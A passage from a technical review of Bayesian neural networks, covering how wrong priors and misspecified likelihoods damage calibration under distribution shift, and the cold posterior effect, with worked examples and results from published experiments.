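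A wrong prior does harm when the features of a test input have a component that the training inputs lacked. Shifted test data, which differ systematically from the training data, are therefore the natural place to look for damage. Having more weights than data is not harmful in itself. At the test point (1, 1), the same model makes a precise forecast that soon stops depending on the prior.

### Sampling the posterior and testing on corrupted images

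*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough early test. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, so poor results could not easily be blamed on a crude approximation of the posterior. The prior was an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1/5. The run used 512 specialised processors, produced 720 networks, and needed as much computation as tens of millions of passes through the data in ordinary training.

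On ordinary test images, the average of these networks was more accurate than any of the alternatives. The researchers then tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images, using 16 corruptions at five intensities. It did worse there than deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and a sampler that needs less computation, and at high intensities it did worse than a single conventionally trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network, although it had been about five percentage points more accurate than that network on clean images.

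These results concern accuracy and log loss more than calibration in the narrow sense. Log loss was poor across the corruptions, but results for the expected calibration error were mixed. A classifier that makes vague predictions for every corrupted image can have poor log loss and still be calibrated. People could still easily recognise the photographs, so this much vagueness reflects a poor prior over functions.

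The same researchers reproduced the effect with a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. When they added noise with standard deviation 3 to the test images, a conventionally trained network classified nearly 60% of them correctly, while a single network drawn from the posterior classified about 20% correctly. Changing the prior's scale did not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to one thousandth did. The derivation above would suggest that lowering the temperature helps, because temperature also acts on the prior and so multiplies the variance in untouched directions by T.

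They also found that most individual weights in the ResNet-20 had about the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. If the data fixed the sum of 100 independent weights exactly and gave no other information, each weight would keep 99% of its prior variance, yet a forecast that depended only on the sum would have no uncertainty.

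### Why dark pixels matter

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data leave at the prior. Their simplest example is the border of an MNIST image, where many pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer receives

Σ xᵢwᵢ + b,

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i. If xᵢ is always zero, wᵢ has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior makes wᵢ independent of the other weights, its posterior is therefore exactly its prior.

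In conventional training, the penalty on squared weights is the only part of the loss that depends on wᵢ, so it pushes wᵢ towards zero. Without a penalty, wᵢ stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Either way, the pixel has little or no effect on the trained network's output, whereas each network drawn from the posterior gives the pixel a random weight.

The difference has no effect until a test image has something other than black at the border. Suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training, their weights have prior variance 1/100, and a test image has noise with standard deviation 3 in those pixels. For a typical noisy image, the pixels' contribution to each first-layer unit has variance 100 × 9 × 1/100 = 9 across posterior draws. A ReLU unit that receives an input of 1 from the clean image now receives 1 plus a random amount with standard deviation 3. It therefore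 outputs 0 in 37% of the sampled networks, and its average output rises from 1 to about 1.76. In the conventionally trained network, the border pixels have no effect and the output is still 1, apart from the effect of any noise in the rest of the image.

The rise in the average matters because averaging does not cancel the effect of the random weights. In a model that is linear in its weights, with a prior centred on zero, a shift into directions the training data did not cover widens the forecast without changing its mean. In a network, the nonlinear units cause the extra spread to change the mean prediction too.

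Pixels that are always zero are a special case. If any weighted sum of the pixels takes the same value in every training image, the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, this applies to the small patches that each filter covers, so regularities shared by all patches cause the problem, while border pixels alone do not. Only linear dependences matter because these layers apply their nonlinear function to weighted sums of their inputs.

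To test this account, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues split the variation in the MNIST images into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with little variation, the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the conventionally trained weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the conventional network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

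If this account is right, random noise should do the most harm because it disturbs every direction, while moving a digit sideways should do less because it barely changes the small patches. Convolutional Bayesian networks did cope well with moved digits. With a fully connected network on MNIST, the sampled posterior and the single network both classified about 98% of clean digits correctly. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 43% for the sampled posterior and 71% for the single network. On brightened images, it fell to 22% and 51%.

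An experiment with very small training sets shows the same weakness without any corruption. With 50 training digits, the sampled posterior reached 53% accuracy and the single network 66%. With 100 digits they reached 65% and 74%, and with 1,000 digits both reached 90%. The network has about 270,000 weights, so it was heavily overparameterised in all three cases. However, 50 images span at most 50 of the 784 directions in pixel space, and ordinary test digits vary in many others. With 1,000 training images, the training and test sets lack variation in much the same directions. The number of weights per example therefore predicts the damage less well than whether the training inputs cover the directions in which test inputs vary.

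### Changing the prior in those directions

Changing the shape of the prior is not enough. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several heavier-tailed distributions on MNIST, and none matched the single network across all the corruptions. This is unsurprising, because if a pixel is dark in every training image, the data leave any independent prior on its weights unchanged.

Their own proposal, the EmpCov prior, changes the variance according to direction. The weights into each first-layer unit have a normal prior with covariance

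aS + εI,

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the prior variance is as + ε, so it is nearly zero where the inputs never vary. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, S is the covariance of the patches.

With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise rose from 33% to 58%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the variant with this prior was the only Bayesian one that consistently matched deep ensembles on log loss and expected calibration error. These tests used small networks and short sampling runs, and some failures remained. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, for instance, the Bayesian average was less accurate than a single network.

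The EmpCov prior also did little against brightness and fog on MNIST, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, and EmpCov does not keep that sum small. A second prior that pulls the sum towards zero helped substantially with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise. Each prior therefore protects against the kind of shift it was designed for.

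EmpCov did worse than the standard prior when the researchers added ten pixels that revealed the correct label during training but not at test time. These pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. In the fully connected network, accuracy was 87% with EmpCov and 91% with the standard prior, and log loss was 1.15 compared with 0.60.

EmpCov assumes that variation absent from the training inputs does not affect the outcome. This is sensible for noise on dark pixels. In the two-weight example, with training inputs spread along (1, 1) around zero, EmpCov sets the prior variance of θ₁ − θ₂ to 2ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 95% interval at (1, −1) shrinks from ±2.77 under the standard prior to ±0.03. If the true difference is 1, it lies inside the standard prior's interval but far outside EmpCov's, so a prior that improves robustness to noise can also cause severe overconfidence.

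*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption to EmpCov, which treats unfamiliar directions as irrelevant. The paper's method, VIDS, lets the prior depend on the test input as well as the training inputs, and increases uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. One motivating case is a regression in which an input barely varies during training, so its effect is almost indistinguishable from the constant term. The ordinary posterior then allows both small and large coefficients for that input. On real and synthetic data, VIDS gave better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods. However, the training data cannot be used to determine which assumption is right for a given application.

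*Walking on the Fiber* (2025) tests an approximate posterior on similar shifts, after fitting it to a conventionally trained network. The approximation's log-likelihood was competitive on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and on some CIFAR-10 corruptions. An approximation can therefore perform competitively under moderate shift, but these results don't show whether exact sampling with a standard prior would still fail.

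### When the true parameter is fixed

Liu and colleagues raise a more general objection, which applies even when the data inform every parameter. In classical statistics, the true parameter is a fixed value, not a draw from a distribution. Any prior that spreads probability over many values therefore wrongly describes where the parameter came from, and the proof that exact Bayesian inference is calibrated on average no longer applies.

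Their argument uses the false confidence theorem, which Balch, Martin and Ferson published in 2019. Under this theorem, some false statement about the parameter will receive a high posterior probability in almost every dataset. In the earlier example, with 24 observations and a standard normal prior, the posterior standard deviation of the mean was 0.2. If the true mean is 0.7, it is false that the mean lies outside the range from 0.695 to 0.705. But the posterior density never exceeds 2, so the range gets at most 2% of the probability and the false statement gets at least 98% in every possible dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that no spread-out prior can guarantee validity for a fixed truth, where validity means that true statements rarely look implausible.

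A Bayesian can answer that nobody could pick out this statement without already knowing the true mean. Suppose instead that an analyst chooses a range of width 0.01 in advance, and that the true mean is drawn from the prior. Among the datasets for which the posterior gives 98% probability to the mean lying outside the range, it does lie outside in 98% of cases. The Bayesian guarantee applies to this average over true means drawn from the prior, and the theorem does not contradict it. Nor does the theorem imply that ordinary intervals fail. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for a normal mean has exactly 95% coverage at every true value, even though the posterior still gives high probability to the false statement that the mean lies outside a tiny range around its true value.

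This answer is convincing for someone whose prior is right, or at least expresses what they believe, but it offers little to someone who chose a prior for convenience. Liu and colleagues have convenience priors in mind, and these are the usual choice for neural networks.

Their simulations suggest that the practical damage varies a lot between models. In one study, the mean and spread of an outcome both depended on a set of predictors, and each dataset had 100 observations. With fixed true coefficients, some posterior regions were too small, and the problem was worse with 20 coefficients than with 6. When the coefficients came from the same distribution as the prior, regions computed by sampling were valid, as the theory predicts. When the prior was 50 times as wide as that distribution, intervals for single coefficients were still largely valid, but joint regions for all 20 were considerably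 too small. The sampler failed to converge in more than a quarter of those runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a second study, which used a factor-analysis model, ordinary Bayesian regions were mostly valid under both a strong and a weak prior.

Liu and colleagues adjust the size of the posterior regions to reach the stated coverage at every fixed parameter value. This method requires a correct likelihood, and it cannot produce useful intervals in directions that the data don't inform. In the two-weight model, the training data have the same distribution for every value of θ₁ − θ₂, and so does any interval computed from them. If that interval is always finite, its coverage falls towards zero as the true difference grows. To cover every possible difference at least 95% of the time, it would have to be infinitely long in at least 95% of datasets. Any useful bound on the forecast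 at (1, −1) must therefore come from an assumption about the difference, whether or not the analyst calls it a prior.

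## How a wrong likelihood damages calibration however much data there is

A wrong likelihood distorts inference even about a parameter that every observation informs, whereas a wrong prior does lasting harm in directions of parameter space that the data don't inform. Jewson notes that more data generally cannot reduce the effect of a misspecified likelihood, even in models with a fixed number of parameters.

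### Where the posterior goes when no parameter is true

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a density g that no parameter value reproduces. With many observations, the log-likelihood per observation at θ is close to its expected value, E[log p(y | θ)]. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, is

KL = E[log g(y)] − E[log p(y | θ)].

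The first term of the KL divergence does not involve θ, so the parameter with the highest expected log-likelihood also has the smallest divergence. If two parameter values differ by 0.01 in expected log-likelihood per observation, then after 2,000 observations the likelihood ratio is about e²⁰, or 485 million, in favour of the better one. Hardly any prior could offset that. In a regular model the posterior therefore concentrates on the KL-closest parameter, θ*.

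Take the normal model with unit variance, and suppose the data are normal with mean μ and variance 4. The divergence is

KL = ½[(μ − θ)² + 4 − 1 − log 4] = ½(μ − θ)² + 0.81.

It is smallest at θ = μ, so the posterior concentrates on the right mean. The remaining 0.81 comes from the wrong variance, and no value of θ can remove it.

The KL-closest parameter is not always the quantity a researcher wants. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) makes this complaint about economics, where statistical guarantees for the KL-closest value don't establish how it relates to the original question. For example, suppose waiting times at a clinic follow an exponential distribution with mean 10 minutes. A normal model converges on the mean. A model with Laplace noise, whose log-likelihood falls in proportion to |y − θ|, converges on the median, which is about 6.9 minutes. An analyst who wants the mean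 but uses the Laplace model therefore becomes more certain of the wrong figure as data accumulate.

The same thing can happen to a whole function. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 noisy observations of a sine curve. The 95% intervals narrowed around the line as data were added, although no straight line can match the curve. If the inputs are spread evenly from −π to π, the KL-closest line is at 0.48 when x = π/2, where the sine is 1. With their noise standard deviation of 0.4 and a flat prior, the interval there extends about 0.27 on either side of its centre with 15 observations and 0.07 with 250.

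Approximating the posterior with variational inference does not avoid the problem. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the variational posterior also centres on the KL-closest value in large samples.

### The posterior's width and the estimate's actual spread

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem of the previous section required a correct likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, drop that requirement. Let s be the score, the gradient of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ, and define two matrices at θ*:

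V = minus the matrix of second derivatives of E[log p(y | θ)],

J = E[s sᵀ].

V measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood peaks, and J measures how much the score varies from one observation to the next. Under the theorem, the posterior becomes indistinguishable from a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. That estimate is itself approximately normal around θ* over repeated datasets, but with a different covariance:

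covariance of the posterior: V⁻¹ / n

covariance of the estimate: V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

With one parameter, both results take only a few steps to derive. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is about −nV(θ − θ̂)²/2 plus a constant, which is the logarithm of a normal density with variance 1/(nV). The scores sum to zero at the estimate θ̂, and moving from θ* to θ̂ changes their sum by about −nV(θ̂ − θ*). So θ̂ − θ* is roughly the sum of the scores at θ* divided by nV. The sum at θ* has variance nJ, so the estimate has variance J/(nV²).

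If the likelihood is correct, J equals V and the two covariances are equal. If it is wrong, a 95% posterior interval has the right centre but usually the wrong width, because the posterior's standard deviation is √(V/J) times that of the estimate. Both standard deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their ratio stays fixed and coverage settles at a value other than 95%.

A wrong likelihood can make credible intervals too narrow or too wide. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that posterior variances can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sandwich variances. Consider a straight-line regression in which a third of the inputs are at each of −1, 0 and 1, and the model assumes the same noise variance everywhere. If the true variance is 6 at the two ends and 0 in the middle, a model that estimates the variance settles on the average, 4.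 Its 95% interval for the intercept has the right coverage, but its 95% interval for the slope contains the true slope only 89% of the time. If the true variance is instead 1.5 at the ends and 9 in the middle, the average is still 4, but the slope's interval has 99.9% coverage.

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that is centred on θ̂ and has the sandwich covariance. In large samples, this generally lowers the expected loss of decisions about θ*.

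### An interval for the mean and an interval for a new observation

In the running example, V = 1 and J = 4, so the posterior is half as wide as it should be. With a flat prior and n observations averaging ȳ, the posterior for the mean is normal with mean ȳ and variance 1/n. The 95% interval is ȳ ± 1.96/√n, but ȳ actually varies around μ with standard deviation 2/√n. The probability that the interval covers μ is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 0.98 of zero, which is 67%.

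This figure is the same at every n. With 100 observations, the interval extends 0.20 on either side when it should extend 0.39, and with 10,000, it extends 0.020 when it should extend 0.039. Assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4 has the same effect on the posterior as counting every observation four times. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model to show how bad the error can get. A true variance of 100 would reduce coverage to 16%, and a true variance of ¼ would raise it to 99.99%.

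Forecasts are overconfident too. The posterior predictive for a new observation is normal with mean ȳ and variance 1 + 1/n, but the difference between the new observation and ȳ has variance 4 + 4/n. The forecast is again half as wide as it should be, so its 95% interval also covers 67% of the time.

The two figures are the same here, but they come from separate failures. The interval for the mean is too narrow because the posterior overstates how precisely the data determine μ. The forecast is too narrow mainly because the model assumes too little noise. Müller's replacement would increase the variance of the distribution for μ to 4/n and restore 95% coverage for μ. The forecast would then have variance 1 + 4/n, and with 100 observations its interval would still cover only 68% of new observations.

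A wider posterior for the mean makes so little difference to the forecast because the posterior collapses to a point as data accumulate. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain the collapse by writing the posterior as the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

(average over Q of the log loss per observation) + KL(Q, prior)/n.

The second term vanishes as n grows. The first is an average of the losses of individual parameter values, so it is smallest when Q puts all its probability on the best one. The forecast then uses only that value, which here gives a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Model uncertainty has gone to zero and the model fixes data uncertainty at 1, so neither accounts for the missing variance of 3.

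McLatchie and colleagues argue that this is the opposite of what scientists want from a measure of uncertainty. One of their examples is the expansion rate of the universe, where measurements contradict the prediction of the standard cosmological model. More measurements of the same kind would narrow that model's posterior without making a cosmologist more confident in the model's best-fitting parameters.

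### Overfitting when a good simple model is available

In the running example, the posterior at least finds the right mean. Grünwald and van Ommen constructed a regression problem in which the posterior doesn't find the right mean until the sample is very large, even though the model contains the true regression function (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014; shorter journal version, 2017).

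The experiment used a family of linear models, where the p-th model included the first p of 50 inputs. Every model assumed normal noise with a single unknown variance. The coefficients and the variance had standard priors, and the prior over p gave more probability to small models. The true function was 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), so the model with four inputs was enough to represent it.

In the control experiment, the inputs were independent standard normals and the noise had variance 1/40, as the model assumes. In the misspecified experiment, each data point was, with probability 1/2, drawn as in the control but with noise variance 1/20; otherwise, its inputs and outcome were all exactly zero. The average noise variance was therefore still 1/40, and the KL-closest parameter was the same in both experiments: four coefficients of 0.1, the rest zero, and variance 1/40. This parameter has the lowest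 expected squared error in the family, and its variance equals that error.

Bayesian inference did very well in the control. In the misspecified experiment, it put most of its probability on models with many inputs, and its coefficients were far from the true ones. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the KL-closest parameter. It was also overconfident, since its actual error exceeded the error it predicted. It recovered slowly, and needed much more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. In the control, the extra inputs made no difference.

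The zero points look harmless, because they lie exactly on the true function. They cause the trouble by making the noise unequal. By the chain rule of probability,

p(D) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, first observation) × …,

so the posterior probability of each model depends on the log loss of its successive forecasts, and each forecast is an average over many parameter values. A single parameter value assumes equal noise everywhere, but an average can imitate unequal noise. At a zero point, nearly all the parameter values with substantial posterior probability predict an outcome near zero, so the averaged forecast can be very narrow. Elsewhere the parameter values disagree, and their disagreement widens the forecast.

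An invented example shows why this can improve log loss. The KL-closest parameter forecasts with variance 0.025 everywhere. In the units of the first section, log σ² + ((y − μ)/σ)², its average loss is −3.69 at the zero points and −1.69 at the others, or −2.69 overall. An averaged forecast might instead have variance 0.0025 at the zero points and 0.02 elsewhere, with wrong coefficients that raise the squared error at the other points from 0.05 to 0.075. Its average loss is then −5.99 at the zero points and −0.16 at the others, or −3.08 overall, which is better than the KL-closest parameter's loss even though its mean is worse.

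Grünwald and van Ommen observed this in their simulations. After about 90 observations, the averaged forecasts had beaten the KL-closest parameter by a margin with probability below e⁻³⁰ under the model and prior. They attribute the problem to using a family of distributions that is not closed under mixing. An average of normal distributions with different means is generally not a normal distribution with the assumed variance, so it can outperform every member of the family in log loss even if each component predicts badly. They accept that someone who cares only about log loss has no reason to abandon Bayes' rule here.

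The same failure occurred with a single model that always used all 50 inputs, so it does not require averaging over models of different sizes. It occurred because the average over the single model's coefficients can also imitate unequal noise. Bayesian inference did eventually recover in these problems, which had finitely many inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen believe it never would with infinitely many, but their evidence for regression comes from simulations. Grünwald and John Langford's proof concerns a more artificial classification problem.

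They describe their design as "evilly chosen", and the effect was weaker when the easy points had a little variance of their own. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 prevented the effect, because no forecast could then be very narrow at the zero points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens.

Labarthe (2026), in *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified*, looked for the same problem in real data. These models place each member of a social or other network at a point in space and make links less likely as distance grows. On all six real graphs tested, forecasts were best with a learning rate w below 1, which gives the likelihood less weight. This is consistent with a wrong likelihood but does not prove it, because Grünwald and van Ommen found that a lower learning rate can also help when the likelihood is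 right and the prior is much too wide.

### The pull of outliers

The log loss, −log p(y | θ), grows without limit as the density at the observation approaches zero, so one strange observation can count heavily against parameter values that fit all the others. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that this is reasonable if the likelihood is right, because the observations that fit worst are then the most informative. It is a poor rule for a large model chosen only to capture the typical behaviour of the data.

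The usual formal description of outliers is the contamination model,

g(y) = (1 − ε) p(y | θ₀) + ε h(y),

in which a fraction ε of the observations come from some other distribution h. An influence function measures how much one further observation changes the result. For the normal model with unit variance and a flat prior, an extra observation y moves the posterior mean by

(y − ȳ)/(n + 1),

which has no upper limit. If 100 observations average zero, an extra one at 30 moves the mean by 0.30, or three posterior standard deviations. Knoblauch and colleagues measured the distance between whole posteriors with and without an extra observation. Under the normal likelihood it kept growing as the observation became more extreme, whereas a robust loss in place of the log loss gave a forecast that ignored the outliers.

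A likelihood with heavier tails also limits the pull of outliers. For a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and unit scale, the score is 5(y − θ)/(4 + (y − θ)²), which peaks at 1.25 when y is 2 above θ and falls to 0.17 when y is 30 above. But Jewson cites work on linear regression in which Student-t tails were sometimes still too light to stop outliers from affecting the fit.

More data do not help, because the proportion of outliers stays the same. Suppose 97% of the observations are standard normal and 3% lie near 10. A normal model with unit variance is then closest to the data distribution in KL divergence when its mean is 0.3. With 10,000 observations, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.28 to 0.32, far from 0, the mean of the standard normal observations.

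Symmetric outliers don't shift the mean, but they still damage the intervals. If 97% of the observations are standard normal and 3% are normal with mean 0 and variance 101, the overall variance is 0.97 + 3.03 = 4, as in the running example. In large samples, the interval for the mean again covers the true mean 67% of the time. The forecast interval of ±1.96 does much better, containing 93% of new observations. Coverage for the mean depends on the variance of the data, but coverage for a new observation depends on the shape of the distribution. If the model estimates the variance, the estimate converges to 4. The forecast interval then widens to ±3.92 and contains 98% of new observations, but it is twice as wide as it needs to be for 97% of the data.

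Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the danger with change-point detection, which means finding the points where a series shifts to a new level. A well-known test case is the well-log record, a series of measurements taken down a borehole. Lasting jumps in the record mark new layers of rock, while isolated spikes are outliers.

In a simplified version, the noise is normal with variance 1, each reading has a 1% chance of starting a new level, and any new level has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100. The current level is known to be 0, and the next reading is a spike to 8. Its density is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ if the level is unchanged and 0.029 if there is a new level, so the posterior odds of a change are about 58 billion to one. Suppose the next 100 readings average zero. Under the model, the spike could be noise, or the level could have changed at the spike and again straight after it. The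 posterior odds still favour two changes by nearly 6 million to one.

The error comes from the noise model. If the likelihood allowed 1% of readings to be outliers with variance 101, the odds after the spike would be about even, and later readings would soon shift them towards no change.

### Which results carry over to neural networks

A network can learn almost any mean function, so it would avoid the straight line's failure on the sine curve. Knoblauch and colleagues accept that this flexibility circumvents most problems with the likelihood. However, a regression network usually combines its flexible function with a rigid noise model, such as

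y = f(x, θ) + normal noise of variance 1.

If the likelihood assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, even the best possible network, which predicts the true mean at every input, has 95% forecast intervals that contain only 67% of new observations. With limited data, the network also fits the noise too closely, because the likelihood gives each observation four times the weight it should have.

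Estimating one variance for all inputs solves only part of the problem. Suppose that a network has learned the mean perfectly, and that the noise variance is 1 for half the inputs and 7 for the other half. The estimated variance is 4, so every 95% interval extends 3.92 either side of the mean. These intervals contain more than 99.9% of the outcomes in the low-noise half and 86% in the high-noise half. Overall coverage is 93%, which looks nearly right. A network that also outputs a variance for each input can correct this, but if the likelihood is still normal, outliers can distort both the mean and the variance.

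Unlike a regression model, a sufficiently flexible classifier has no comparable noise model to get wrong, because its softmax output can represent any set of class probabilities at a given input. Its likelihood can still misdescribe how the data were produced, for example by treating near-identical photographs as independent or ignoring how the labels were curated. A single outlier also affects a classifier less. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's output is (y − f)/σ², which grows without limit as the error grows. In classification, the derivative with respect to the score of the recorded class is 1 minus that class's probability, so it never exceeds 1, even when the label is wrong.

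The mechanism that Grünwald and van Ommen found requires a model that has many adjustable coefficients and assumes equal noise, fitted to data with unequal noise. Regression networks often meet these conditions. Their experiment with all 50 inputs is the closest to a network, since a network with fixed hidden layers is linear in its output weights. They did not test networks, so applying their result to networks is an argument by analogy.

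The classical theorem about the posterior's width does not apply to neural-network weights. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists a non-singular Fisher information matrix among the conditions that Kleijn and van der Vaart use for independent observations. They also need a unique KL-closest parameter. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks violates both conditions, so V⁻¹ does not exist and neither covariance formula is defined for the weights. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the usual smoothness conditions but requires a log-likelihood that is concave in the parameters, which also excludes networks with hidden layers.

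The argument about expected log-likelihood still applies to the functions a network computes. All weight settings that give the KL-closest forecasts have the same expected log-likelihood, so no amount of data separates them. The posterior over weights can therefore stay spread out while the forecasts converge to a single function plus the assumed noise. They converge only at inputs like those in the training data, because elsewhere the forecasts still depend on the prior.

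## What cold posteriors reveal about the prior and the likelihood

A wrong prior or likelihood is hard to detect directly, but either can cause the cold posterior effect, which is easy to measure. A Bayesian network shows this effect when it predicts better after a researcher sharpens its posterior by lowering the temperature T below 1. When this happens, some part of the model or the computation was probably wrong, but researchers have disagreed about the effect's causes since 2020.

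### The discovery

Wenzel and colleagues measured the effect in two networks, both with a standard normal prior on every weight. One was the ResNet-20 from their check of the prior, trained on CIFAR-10. The other was a text classifier trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to judge whether a review was positive.

Their sampler is ordinary training with added noise. With U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ), each step is

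m ← (1 − hc) m − h∇U(θ) + √(2chT) ε,

θ ← θ + hm,

where m is the current direction of travel, h is a step size, c is a friction constant and ε is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. A small batch of examples supplies an estimate of the gradient. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and the method becomes gradient descent with momentum. At T = 1, small enough steps eventually produce draws from the Bayesian posterior. The temperature is therefore a single number that a researcher can change while leaving the model and the data alone. For CIFAR-10, the sampler made 1,500 passes through the data and produced 27 networks, whose predictions the researchers averaged.

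At T = 1, the averaged ResNet-20 classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single conventionally trained network. Its log loss was 0.36. Accuracy and log loss improved a lot at temperatures below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged networks did better than the single one. On the film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was 82.0%, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and the expected calibration error on both tasks.

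The comparison between temperatures is better controlled than the comparison with conventional training, because the conventional ResNet-20 had a penalty on squared weights equivalent to a prior variance of about 0.01 or less, whereas the Bayesian one had a prior variance of 1. This difference doesn't explain why cold posteriors predict better, since Wenzel and colleagues repeated the temperature sweep with prior variances from 0.001 to 10 and with batches of 32 to 256 photographs, and the best temperature was below 1 every time.

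Others had already used cold posteriors without drawing attention to them. Wenzel and colleagues listed four earlier papers that sampled at temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1000, two of them by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

### Why a cold optimum points to an error

If the prior and likelihood are right, the predictive distribution from exact Bayesian inference is the true distribution of the outcome given the data. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, no other temperature can achieve a lower log loss than T = 1 on average over problems drawn from the prior.

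A linear regression model shows what moves the optimum. With a normal prior and normal noise, changing the temperature leaves the posterior mean alone and multiplies the posterior variance by T. Let s² be the noise variance that the model assumes, and let v be the posterior variance of the function at a test input when T = 1. The forecast then has variance s² + Tv. If the true noise variance is σ² and the posterior mean misses the true function by e, the expected log loss is, up to a constant and a factor of ½,

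log(s² + Tv) + (σ² + e²) / (s² + Tv).

This is smallest when the forecast variance equals σ² + e², so the best temperature is

T* = (e² + σ² − s²) / v.

If the prior and likelihood are both correct, σ² equals s² and e² equals v on average, so T* = 1. The optimum is cold if the posterior variance exceeds the actual squared error, or if the model assumes more noise than the data contain. If T* is negative, T = 0 is best.

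A prior that is too wide can cause the first of these problems. In the earlier model with two weights, the data gave no information about the difference θ₁ − θ₂. If the prior variance of each weight is 100 but the true weights have variance 1, the best temperature for forecasts at (1, −1) is 0.01. An approximation that overstates the posterior variance has the same effect. A best temperature below 1 therefore suggests that the forecasts are too spread out, but it doesn't show which part of the model or computation is responsible.

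Luck can also push the best temperature, T*, below 1. With a single unknown mean and a perfect model, this happens in 68% of datasets. But with 1,000 separately estimated means, T* stays close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. A T* below 1/10 on thousands of test photographs is very unlikely to be luck.

Wenzel and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data for which the prior and likelihood were correct. They drew a small network from the prior, with ten units per layer, and used it to label 100 training points and 10,000 test points. They then fitted networks with one to three layers. T = 1 gave the best predictions, both with their sampler and with the more exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Cold posteriors are therefore not better for all neural networks. The control is weaker evidence about the ResNet-20, because a sampler that works with ten units per layer could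 still fail in a much larger network.

### The retest with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues tried to remove doubts about the sampler and the likelihood. They used the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run described earlier, with about 70,000 gradient evaluations on the full training set for each sampled network. They also left out data augmentation, the usual random flipping and shifting of training images. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

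At T = 1, the networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks, 86.5% for mean-field variational inference and 83.4% for a single conventionally trained network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the best log loss on CIFAR-10, on its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and on the film reviews. The single network had the worst expected calibration error, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was similar to that of the remaining methods. Its averaged predictions were somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10.

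The researchers tested six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, while lower temperatures slightly improved the expected calibration error. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code on this task and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, well above the 82.0% in the original paper, so the cold posterior effect on film reviews is doubtful.

On photographs they could reproduce it. They ran the original sampler at two temperatures, with and without augmentation:

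| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

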